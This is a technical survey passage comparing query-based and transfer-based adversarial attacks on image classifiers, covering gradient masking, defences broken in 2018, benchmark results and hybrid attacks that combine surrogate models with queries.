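| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
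|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

They concluded that the choice of gradient-free optimiser is relatively unimportant. The target network may matter more. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the success of NES varies between networks, probably because its gradient estimates are unstable on networks whose outputs change abruptly.

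### Gradient masking

Gradient masking sometimes arises by accident during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds numbers, as JPEG compression does.
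- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence is random, as with random resizing and padding.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** become too large or too small to use, typically because the defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying the image.

SPSA can get past gradient masking because it compares the margin at two separate points, whereas an exact gradient gives the slope at only one. For example, the loss 2x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) has a steady slope of 2 with tiny, rapid ripples. Its exact derivative swings between −8 and 12, so it often has the wrong sign. With δ = 0.01, SPSA's estimate always lies between 1.4 and 2.6.

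Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget does not raise the success rate. They warned that the signs may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They object that defences that add random noise inside the network can hide their gradients without showing these signs.

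### Obscurity

Gradient masking explains why gradient attacks fail, but a transfer attack never uses the target's gradients and can fail for other reasons. Uesato and colleagues introduced a broader idea, obscurity, that covers both. They start from the true adversarial risk, the average loss when every image is replaced by the worst one within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers measure the loss under a particular attack instead. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

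obscurity = true risk − measured risk

If the loss is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, each risk is an error rate. Suppose a defence keeps 75% accuracy under a transfer attack, so its measured risk is 25%. If a stronger attack cuts accuracy to 10%, the true risk is at least 90% and the obscurity to the transfer attack is at least 65 percentage points. Both could be higher, because an even stronger attack might fool the model on the remaining 10% of images.

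The definition is useful even before anyone has found the stronger attack. An evaluator can ask whether the chosen attack would find adversarial examples if they existed, rather than whether the model has any. A transfer attack often would not, because it optimises the image for the surrogate, and extra iterations will not make that image fool a target with different weaknesses.

### The defences that broke in 2018

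Uesato and colleagues tested this on defences that had done well in their original evaluations. They first ran the same kind of test as the original, then an attack suited to the complete defended model. They used ε = 2 for the ImageNet tests and ε = 8 for the CIFAR-10 test.

| Defence | Earlier kind of test | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | PGD transferred from the undefended model | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
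| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | FGSM transferred from the undefended model | 75% | SPSA | Under 10% |
| HGD, the guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Transfer from the undefended model | 75% | PGD through the denoiser and classifier | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns | 36% | Gradient steps with a new random pattern each time | About 1% |

SPSA was necessary only for the first two defences. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, but SPSA treats compression and classification as a single function and needs only the final scores. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image look more like the training data before classifying it. The gradient vanishes when backpropagated through that long optimisation, a problem SPSA also avoids. But each query has to run the whole clean-up process, so the researchers could test only 100 images. They regard this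 computational burden as a form of obscurity, since a longer attack might find more adversarial examples.

HGD is the clearest example of how transfer tests can mislead, because its gradients were never masked. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so PGD can backpropagate through it without any special technique. But the original "white-box" evaluation generated adversarial images on the undefended classifier and then tested them on the defended one. HGD lost almost no accuracy in that test, but an attacker with full access could fool it on every image.

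The attack on random resizing draws one random transformation per step, as DI-FGSM does, but it uses the target's own gradients. The earlier attack had averaged over 21 fixed patterns, and its images may have overfitted to them. Uesato and colleagues tested the resizing alone, without the ensemble adversarially trained network that the contest entry used.

These results are consistent with the contest scores. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and do not know which defence it uses. But that protection was weaker than it looked, since TI-DIM later fooled HGD on 82.6% of images by transfer alone, though with a budget eight times as large.

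A related defence used a generative model to flag images that looked unlike the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made by PGD. But when Uesato and colleagues changed PGD to lower the margin and make the image look more typical at the same time, the detector caught none of the new examples.

Athalye and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time by repairing the gradient instead of estimating it from queries. When a clean-up step leaves the image nearly unchanged, they run it normally but treat it as if it did nothing when they pass the gradient back. Of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy at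 nearly the same budget as in the SPSA test. Two such different attacks are unlikely to produce such similar results by accident, so the original 75% was almost certainly due to a weak test.

Adversarial training held up against SPSA. A CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD examples kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This was a serious test, because with 8,192 vectors per step the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the true gradient on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive", because both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples, but it makes hidden gradients an unlikely explanation for the model's robustness.

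### What researchers use SPSA for now

SPSA is now used mainly to check white-box results. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) uses it as a gradient-free attack alongside FGSM and PGD, and *DeepProv* (2025) includes both SPSA and Square Attack. NES is also still used, for example in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024).

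A typical defence paper reports SPSA in one column of its results. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used 256 samples per estimate and 100 iterations on CIFAR-10. Their results include:

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.32% | 61.05% | 51.92% |
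| TRADES | 56.30% | 61.15% | 53.07% |
| MAIL | 60.49% | 59.25% | 47.11% |

SPSA is the weakest attack on standard adversarial training and its common variant TRADES, as expected when gradients are informative. MAIL, which gives some training images more weight than others, is the only one of the thirteen methods compared on which SPSA beats PGD. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe, and AutoAttack confirms that PGD had greatly overestimated MAIL's robustness. But SPSA with 256 samples understates the problem, lowering the robustness estimate by only about 1 point, compared with 13 for AutoAttack.

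It gave a much stronger signal in tests by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. Kernel machines classify an input by comparing it with the training examples, and a random-feature classifier approximates one with a large set of random waves. Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA to check that PGD had not overestimated the robustness of such models. They found no sign of masking in most of them, but one kind of random-feature classifier was an exception. On a set of small images of handwritten Japanese characters, its accuracy was:

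| ε | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20 | 81.08% | 8.55% |

Tested with PGD alone, this classifier would have seemed very robust. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gap to how its waves are chosen, which gives some of them extremely high frequencies. Like the ripples in the example above, these waves make the exact gradient a poor guide but hardly affect a comparison between two separate points.

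The same study also shows that high accuracy under SPSA is not evidence of robustness. On another kernel machine and the same set of characters, with ε = 40, accuracy was 69.24% under SPSA but 11.37% under PGD.

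## Transfer and query attacks compared on the same models

In most direct comparisons, query attacks fool the target model on more images than transfer attacks do. The size of this lead depends heavily on the attacker's surrogate model, and the lead disappears on some targets. Results from the papers that introduced the attacks can't be compared directly, because the papers measured different things.

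### Why the original results don't compare

M-DI²-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 63.9% of images with one surrogate, while Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.7%. The 36-point gap can't be attributed to query access alone, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the target model.

The papers use different perturbation budgets. The DI-FGSM paper used ε = 15, the TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM papers 16, and the Square Attack paper 12.75. The SPSA tests on ImageNet used 2, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 4. The budget affects the success rate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that DI-FGSM's success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 71.3% at ε = 4 to 94.6% at ε = 16.

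A transfer attack submits one image, while Square Attack could submit up to 10,000. Suya and colleagues measured Square Attack's success rate with a single query, when it has only added its random starting pattern. The rate was about 35% on Inception-v3 at ε = 16, while almost all the transfer attacks they ran with four surrogates came close to 100% on normally trained targets at the same ε.

Papers also count successes differently. Suppose a network misclassifies 220 of 1,000 images before any attack. The attack fools it on 78 of the 780 it classified correctly and moves 44 of the 220 from one wrong label to another. The success rate is 10% among images the network first classified correctly, 12.2% if any change of label counts, and 29.8% if any wrong label counts. Most of the original papers used something close to the first definition, Djilani and colleagues used the second, and the 2026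 benchmark of transfer attacks apparently used the third.

Finally, some results are for targeted attacks, which took Square Attack over 20 times as many queries on Inception-v3.

### Studies that ran both kinds of attack

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet models. Djilani and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench on 5,000 images. *ARBiBench* (2023) covers binarized networks, which save memory by restricting their weights to two values. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported results for PI-FGSM alongside their own attack, which searches a diffusion model's internal representation.

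| Study | Transfer attacks | Query attacks | ε | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | DI | SPSA | 8 (CIFAR-10), 16 (ImageNet) | 20,000 |
| Djilani and colleagues | DI, TI | Square | 4, with some tests at 8 and 16 | 1,000 |
| *ARBiBench* | SI-NI-FGSM | SPSA, Square | About 8 for transfer | 10,000 for SPSA, 5,000 for Square |
| Chen and colleagues | PI | Square, inside a diffusion model | No pixel limit for the query attack | 360 or 720 |

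The table lists only the attacks relevant to this comparison. None of these studies ran all three transfer attacks (DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM) and both query attacks (Square Attack and SPSA). *ARBiBench* includes both query attacks but allows SPSA twice as many queries as Square Attack, and its transfer attack is not one of those three.

*BlackboxBench* is much larger. Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. They name MCG the best score-based attack, CISA the best decision-based attack and SIA the best untargeted transfer attack. But their "PI" is not the patch-wise attack, so the benchmark does not include all five attacks either.

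Any ranking of all five therefore has to combine separate experiments. Differences within one experiment are much better evidence than differences between two.

### Normally trained targets

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, SPSA was much more effective than diverse inputs (DI) against an undefended ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.6% of images correctly before the attacks, 73.3% under DI and none under SPSA. They also searched for the smallest change each attack needed to fool the network on each image. The median was about 13 for DI and less than 1 for SPSA.

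However, DI's surrogate was a poor choice for ordinary targets. For every CIFAR-10 target except TRADES itself, Dong and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a TRADES model, which is adversarially trained, because examples made on less robust models rarely fool robust ones. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary surrogate with a robust one of the same architecture, DI's success on an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 66.0% to 15.3%. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore a weak estimate of what transfer attacks can do.

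The surrogate may also explain why DI did no better than I-FGSM on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the surrogate was a ResNet-152, DI and MI-FGSM both improved on I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM overfits more on ImageNet because the images are larger. The image size and the surrogate both changed between the two experiments, so the results can't separate these explanations.

The ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues are fairer to transfer attacks. With ε = 4 and an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, the success rates on an ordinary ResNet-50 were 71.3% for DI, 57.8% for MI-FGSM and 43.6% for TI. Square Attack, with up to 1,000 queries, reached 79.0%.

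Djilani and colleagues report the Square Attack figure inconsistently. They compare it with a result on a robust network at ε = 4, but elsewhere they give 79% for ε = 16 and twice as many queries. The smaller budget is more plausible. Oe and colleagues measured 84.6% for Square Attack on a normally trained ResNet-50 with ε = 4 and 1,000 queries. Their figure includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack, roughly a quarter of ImageNet for a ResNet-50. Excluding those images gives about 80%, close to the 79% that Djilani and colleagues report.

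If the figure is for ε = 4, Square Attack with 1,000 queries led ten gradient steps on a surrogate by only about 8 points. The surrogate was well matched to the target, being a wider version of the same architecture and also trained on ImageNet. Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers is usually much weaker, whereas Square Attack does not use a surrogate. Square Attack also had only a tenth of its original query limit.

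TI's low result comes from its smoothing. Djilani and colleagues list momentum and random resizing among the settings for both DI and TI, so their TI is closer to TI-DIM and differs from their DI mainly in using a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel. TI scored 27.7 points below DI at ε = 4 and 11 points below it at ε = 16 (83.5% against 94.6%). Dong's group had recommended a 7 by 7 kernel for ordinary targets, so a narrower kernel would probably have done better here.

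The only comparison of PI-FGSM with a version of Square Attack is much looser. Chen and colleagues tested eleven normally trained models, whose accuracy averaged 89.4% before the attacks. PI-FGSM reduced this to 44.3%, averaged over using each of the other models as the surrogate. Square Attack, run inside a diffusion model, reduced it to 37.7% with up to 360 queries and 24.1% with up to 720. The query attack had no limit on pixel changes, yet its images were more natural as measured by FID, at about 59 compared with 94 for PI-FGSM. These results show that a few hundred queries can beat patch-wise noise when a diffusion model generates the image, but they are little help in comparing PI-FGSM with the ordinary, pixel-based Square Attack.

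The target's architecture also affects how many queries an attack needs. Zheng and colleagues found ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 more robust to query attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and attributed this to smoother decision boundaries. The difference can vanish with enough queries, as it did for Square Attack in tests by Krone's group.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training narrows the gap between SPSA and transfer. The robust surrogate chosen by Dong and colleagues also suited these CIFAR-10 targets. NATTACK, another score-based attack, learns a distribution of images around the original from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial. The table shows accuracies at ε = 8, with up to 20,000 queries for the query attacks.

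| Target | No attack | DI transfer | SPSA | NATTACK | White-box I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

SPSA lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points more than DI does, but it is still much weaker than the white-box attack. NATTACK roughly matches the white-box attack with the same number of queries as SPSA. On the model with standard adversarial training, the gap between SPSA and NATTACK (12.5 points) was larger than the gap between DI and SPSA (8.9 points). The choice of gradient-free optimiser therefore matters a good deal at 20,000 queries on a robust model. Uesato and colleagues had concluded that it matters little, but they compared SPSA mainly with NES, its close relative, and allowed far more queries.

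On ImageNet, adversarial training almost stops transfer from an ordinary surrogate. These are the success rates that Djilani and colleagues found at ε = 4, with the white-box AutoAttack for reference:

| Robust target | AutoAttack | Square, 1,000 queries | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
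| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

DI's success rate falls from 71.3% on the ordinary ResNet-50 to about 2% on the adversarially trained one. Square Attack's falls from 79.0% to 16.1%, which is seven times DI's rate on the adversarially trained model.

Square Attack does worse on the stronger models in the lower half of the table, probably because fewer images are vulnerable at all. On every row, it succeeds about 32% to 41% as often as AutoAttack. The number of images that any attack can fool drops by nearly half from ResNet-18 to Swin-L, which accounts for most of Square Attack's decline. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the stronger models' decision boundaries have a different shape from the surrogate's, but this cannot be the reason because Square Attack has no surrogate.

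Larger budgets help transfer only a little. At ε = 16, DI reached a success rate of 12.1% on the robust ResNet-50, and TI reached 15.6%. Running five times as many iterations raised these rates to 14.4% and 18.7%. Square Attack exceeded 20% on models with standard adversarial training at this budget.

A model's rank against white-box attacks does not always match its rank against transfer attacks. One of the nine defences combines a robust network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack fools it on 25.5% of images, the lowest rate of the nine, but DI fools it on 2.7%, about three times DI's rate on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues think the ordinary network is the weak point because it resembles the surrogate. Anyone who expects attackers to use public, normally trained surrogates should also test such a combination against transfer attacks.

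Ensemble adversarial training protects networks mainly against transferred noise. Chen and colleagues tested three networks trained this way and a related, older Inception-v3. With up to 720 queries per image, their best query attack without extra guidance reduced the average accuracy of these four models to 9.6%, compared with 12.1% for the eleven normally trained models, although the defended networks started from a lower accuracy, 83.2%. The defended networks were evidently no harder to attack with queries than the normally trained ones, at least when the attack does not limit pixel changes.

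### Matching the surrogate to the target

Much of Square Attack's advantage over transfer attacks on robust ImageNet models comes from the transfer attacks' use of an ordinary surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated DI and TI with an ordinary and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. The table adds their Square Attack results on the same targets, again at ε = 4.

| Target | DI, ordinary surrogate | DI, robust surrogate | TI, ordinary surrogate | TI, robust surrogate | Square |
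|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 66.0% | 15.3% | 41.5% | 8.5% | 79.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 13.8% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 8.7% |

With a robust surrogate, DI matches Square Attack on Swin-L and slightly beats it on ConvNeXt-L, without using any queries. Square Attack still does better on ResNet-18. More queries would help Square Attack on all three models, so DI's results on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are competitive only when the attacker is limited to about 1,000 queries. Still, comparing attacks on robust targets with only ordinary surrogates can make queries look several times more useful than they are.

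TI loses its small advantage over DI once the surrogate is robust, as smoothing also did in the tests by Gao's group.

Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images to find out why the match matters. Gradients from robust targets aligned more closely with those from robust surrogates than with those from ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy. They attribute this to the models relying on the same image frequencies.

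An attacker who can't query the target has to choose a surrogate by guessing whether the target is robust, a guess that query attacks don't require. Using a robust surrogate against an ordinary ResNet-50 lowers DI's success rate by about 51 points. Using an ordinary surrogate against the robust Swin-L lowers it by about 8 points, but that is nine-tenths of DI's success on that model. A slightly robust surrogate may be a reasonable compromise, because such surrogates transferred strongly to ordinary convolutional targets in tests by Zhao's group.

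### Defences that randomise or clean the input

A transfer attack can beat a query-based attack when the model uses randomness, although query-based attacks usually do better. Random self-ensemble (RSE) adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues measured its accuracy as 86.1% without an attack, 60.2% under the transfer attack DI and 78.7% under the query-based attack SPSA. The median change needed to fool the network was about 11 for DI and 53 for SPSA.

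SPSA fails because it estimates the gradient from small differences between the model's outputs. Suppose the margin at two nearby images differs by 0.02, but the defence's noise shifts each output by about 0.1. The sign of the measured difference is then nearly random, and dividing by the tiny distance between the images magnifies the error. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it computes gradients on a surrogate model instead of estimating them from the defended model's outputs.

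RSE is still not robust, since a white-box attack that averages over the noise cut its accuracy to 23.5%, and NATTACK, which uses only queries, cut it to 48.6%. On ImageNet, two randomised defences, RandMix and random resizing with padding, also kept higher accuracy than the other models under most query attacks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to unreliable feedback.

JPEG compression gave the opposite result on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 80.9% without an attack, 61.1% under DI and 2.1% under SPSA. Both tests are needed to assess these defences, because JPEG compression and RSE looked about equally robust under transfer but differed by 77 points under SPSA.

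### What each attack assumes about the attacker

In their *SoK*, Suya and colleagues argue that many comparisons are unfair because the attacks assume different kinds of access. Their taxonomy classifies attacks by query access, the kind of output the target returns, how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

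A downloaded surrogate also gives the attacker information about its training data, because its weights depend on that data. In the usual ImageNet tests of DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, the attacker therefore has a surrogate trained on the same data as the target, but can't query the target. Square Attack and SPSA require no training data, but they assume the attacker can query the target repeatedly and see its full scores. Because each attacker has access that the other lacks, a higher success rate for one attack doesn't show that it is the better method for an attacker with the other kind of access.

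Many combinations remain unexplored. For example, none of the 164 attacks in the survey addresses an attacker with plenty of data that only partly overlaps with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, because an attacker can easily find large image collections but not a company's private training data.

Unequal access can also make a new attack look better than it is. ODS-RGF, a newer query attack, used four surrogates and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates, its average fell to 117, so the original difference came mostly from having surrogates.

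An attack that uses more information from the model's output isn't always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks on a model that returns only its top label and that label's score. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat the version of NES for this setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of that query range. A comparison should therefore include attacks that need less access than the attacker has.

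### Iterations, time and easy images

Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 for longer than the usual 40 iterations to show why a fixed number of iterations is a poor basis for comparison. Diverse inputs with momentum succeeded on less than 20% of images at first and nearly 80% after enough iterations. The longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of Admix.

Comparing attacks after the same number of iterations can also give the wrong ranking. After 100 iterations, DI-FGSM with momentum did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient using different regions of the image. But each DI-FGSM iteration took about half as long, and DI-FGSM did better when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch. The ranking of query attacks can also depend on whether queries or time are limited. In a test of two decision-based attacks, BayesOpt fooled more images with a small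 number of queries, while RayS fooled more in a given time.

A transfer attacker can learn little from the surrogate about when to stop. In these tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target continued to rise. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten iterations even though the loss on the surrogates kept increasing. A query attacker can stop as soon as the target returns a wrong label, an advantage that doesn't appear in a table of success rates.

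Easy images also distort the average query count. If Square Attack fools about 35% of images with its first query, those images don't test the search that follows. Suppose 35 images out of 100 take one query each and the other 65 take 300. The average is about 195 queries. With 60 easy images instead of 35, the average drops to about 121, even though the attack searches no better. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries with many kinds of attack, so the choice of images can change the average considerably.

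Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, in which attacks differ more. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst transfer attacks they tested were about 30 points apart, whereas nearly all succeeded on ordinary targets at ε = 16. Their comparisons used only 100 images, so small differences between attacks are not reliable.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. In white-box tests by Dong and colleagues, TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at ε = 12.75 but less accurate at ε = 38.25. They recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of iterations or queries.

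### Costs and weaknesses

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier results for PI-FGSM. Success rates are for untargeted attacks, and the SPSA figures are the approximate share of correctly classified images whose classification the attack changed.

| Attack | Access needed | Queries per image | Computation per image | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets | What makes it fail |
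|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | A surrogate trained on similar data | None before the final image | About 10 gradients on the surrogate | 71% at ε = 4; 95% at ε = 16 | Under 3% with an ordinary surrogate, 7–14% with a robust one, at ε = 4 | A surrogate whose robustness differs from the target's |
| TI-FGSM | Same as DI | None before the final image | About 10 gradients, plus smoothing | 44% at ε = 4; 84% at ε = 16 | Under 3% with an ordinary surrogate, 5–12% with a robust one, at ε = 4 | Ordinary targets, especially transformers, and a poorly matched surrogate |
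| PI-FGSM | Same as DI | None before the final image | About 10 gradients, plus spreading the excess | 45–62% at ε = 16 | 6–9% at ε = 16 with ordinary surrogates | Transformers, and robust targets when the surrogate is ordinary |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Up to 1,000 here; 10,000 in the original tests | One run of the target per query | 79% at ε = 4 | 9–21% at ε = 4 | Random or rescaled scores; a very low query limit |
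| SPSA | Class scores | Up to 20,000 here; over a million in some tests | One run of the target per query | 100% at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 | 24–30% at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 | Random scores; too few queries for the size of the image |

Only the results for DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and Square Attack come from the same experiments. PI-FGSM was tested at four times their budget, and SPSA on much smaller images, so those two rows do not show how either attack would rank against the others.

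Transfer attacks also take much less computation. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as classifying an image, so ten steps of DI-FGSM take about as much work as 30 queries. Square Attack with 1,000 queries takes over 30 times as much computation as DI-FGSM, though the target's owner does most of it. Some stronger transfer attacks reduce this difference. Djilani and colleagues count 60 runs of the surrogate per image for variance tuning and 150 for Admix.

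The comparison also depends on the number of images. A transfer attacker can find a good surrogate once and reuse it for every image, whereas a query attacker has to start again for each one. Altering 10,000 images with Square Attack could take 10 million queries, at 1,000 per image. A service is far more likely to notice that many queries than the 10,000 submissions of a transfer attack, which sends each image once.

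## Attacks that combine a surrogate with queries

A hybrid attack uses both a surrogate and queries to the target. Some hybrids generate an adversarial image on the surrogate and use it as the starting point for a query-based attack. Others use the surrogate's gradient to choose which changes to try, or use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate. Hybrids can cut the number of queries by more than 90% on ordinary targets, but by little or nothing on adversarially trained ones unless the surrogate is robust too.

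### Starting from a transferred image

An image that fails to transfer can still be a good starting point for a query attack, as Suya, Chi and colleagues found in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019). Their method handles each image in three steps:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates at once, using the sum of their losses.
2. Send the result to the target. If it succeeds, stop after this one query.
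3. If it fails, start a query attack from the failed image. The budget still limits the distance from the original image, not from the new starting point.

They tried this with NES and AutoZOOM, which also estimates gradients but uses an autoencoder to search fewer dimensions. The attacks on ordinary targets had to produce the least likely label. The table gives total queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successful attacks.

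| Target | Transferred at once | Query attack | Starting from the original | Starting from the surrogates' image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

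Only part of the saving comes from images that transfer immediately. On the CIFAR-10 images that did not transfer, AutoZOOM's average still fell from 2,143 queries to 781. On ImageNet, where almost no images transferred, the better starting point reduced NES's queries by 23%.

Hybrid-Square, from the *SoK* by Suya and colleagues, makes adversarial examples on four surrogates and runs Square Attack on the images whose examples fail to transfer. The surrogates cut Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117. ODS-RGF, a hybrid that uses surrogate gradients, averaged 1,242. Square Attack succeeded on every image with or without surrogates, and ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

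The test setup came from *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), which introduced ODS-RGF. It used targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with ε = 12.75, randomly chosen target labels, 300 images and a limit of 60,000 queries. The *SoK* reports identical results for Square Attack and ODS-RGF, so Hybrid-Square was probably its only new run.

Hybrid-Square saved 95% of queries, while NES saved only 23% on ImageNet. If the images that failed to transfer still took 2,317 queries each, Hybrid-Square's average of 117 would require about 95% of images to transfer immediately, compared with 3.4% in the 2019 test. A stronger transfer attack could explain much of this difference, but the *SoK* does not name the attack that made Hybrid-Square's images. The harder target labels in the 2019 test may also have contributed.

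Surrogates can also help an attacker decide which images to try first. In the 2019 paper, Suya and colleagues ranked images by how quickly PGD fooled the surrogates. Against a robust CIFAR-10 model, they needed about 20 queries to find ten adversarial examples among 1,000 images, compared with 101 in random order. After trying every image once, they ranked the failures by the target's scores. Finding ten more then took 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order. Ranking is useful to an attacker who needs only a few successes, from any images.

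### Using the surrogate's gradient to guide the search

SPSA and NES need many queries because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the target's gradient. P-RGF, the method in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. It builds on RGF, a gradient estimator similar to NES. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, outlines the procedure:

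1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
2. Use some queries to estimate the cosine of the angle between v and the target's gradient.
3. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 based on that cosine, and build the sampling directions.
4. Query the target along each direction, and combine the measured changes into a gradient estimate.

Each sampling direction is

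uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to v. With λ = 0 the surrogate has no influence, and with λ = 1 every direction is the surrogate's gradient. At λ = 0.25, each direction has a cosine of 0.5 with v.

The 2019 hybrid paper did not pursue this idea because the gradients of its surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular. But even a small cosine between the two gradients can save many queries. By the formula given earlier, SPSA needs about 380 random vectors on a 224 by 224 colour image to match a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient.

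ODS-RGF gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, sums the surrogate's logits with those weights and computes the gradient of the sum. It then queries the target along this gradient and repeats the process with new weights. The directions from one ImageNet surrogate therefore span at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, instead of the image's 150,528. Tashiro and colleagues found that changing images along these directions varied a ResNet-50's outputs about ten times as much as Gaussian noise did. Directions from an untrained surrogate did not have this effect.

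With a single ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a ResNet-50 as the target, ε = 12.75 and up to 10,000 queries, they obtained these results:

| Attack | Untargeted: success | Average queries | Targeted: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no surrogate | 97.0% | 520 | 25.0% | 2,971 |
| P-RGF | 99.7% | 88 | 65.3% | 2,123 |
| ODS-RGF | 100% | 74 | 92.0% | 985 |

Both hybrids greatly improve on RGF, but RGF is a weak baseline. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed 60 queries in untargeted attacks, while ODS-RGF needed 78 with four surrogates.

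Even ODS-RGF's lead in the targeted test depends on leaving failures out of the average. Its reported average of 1,242 queries must exclude them, because it failed on 2.3% of images, and at 60,000 queries each those failures alone would add about 1,400. Including them at that count raises the average to about 2,600, which is more than Square Attack's 2,317.

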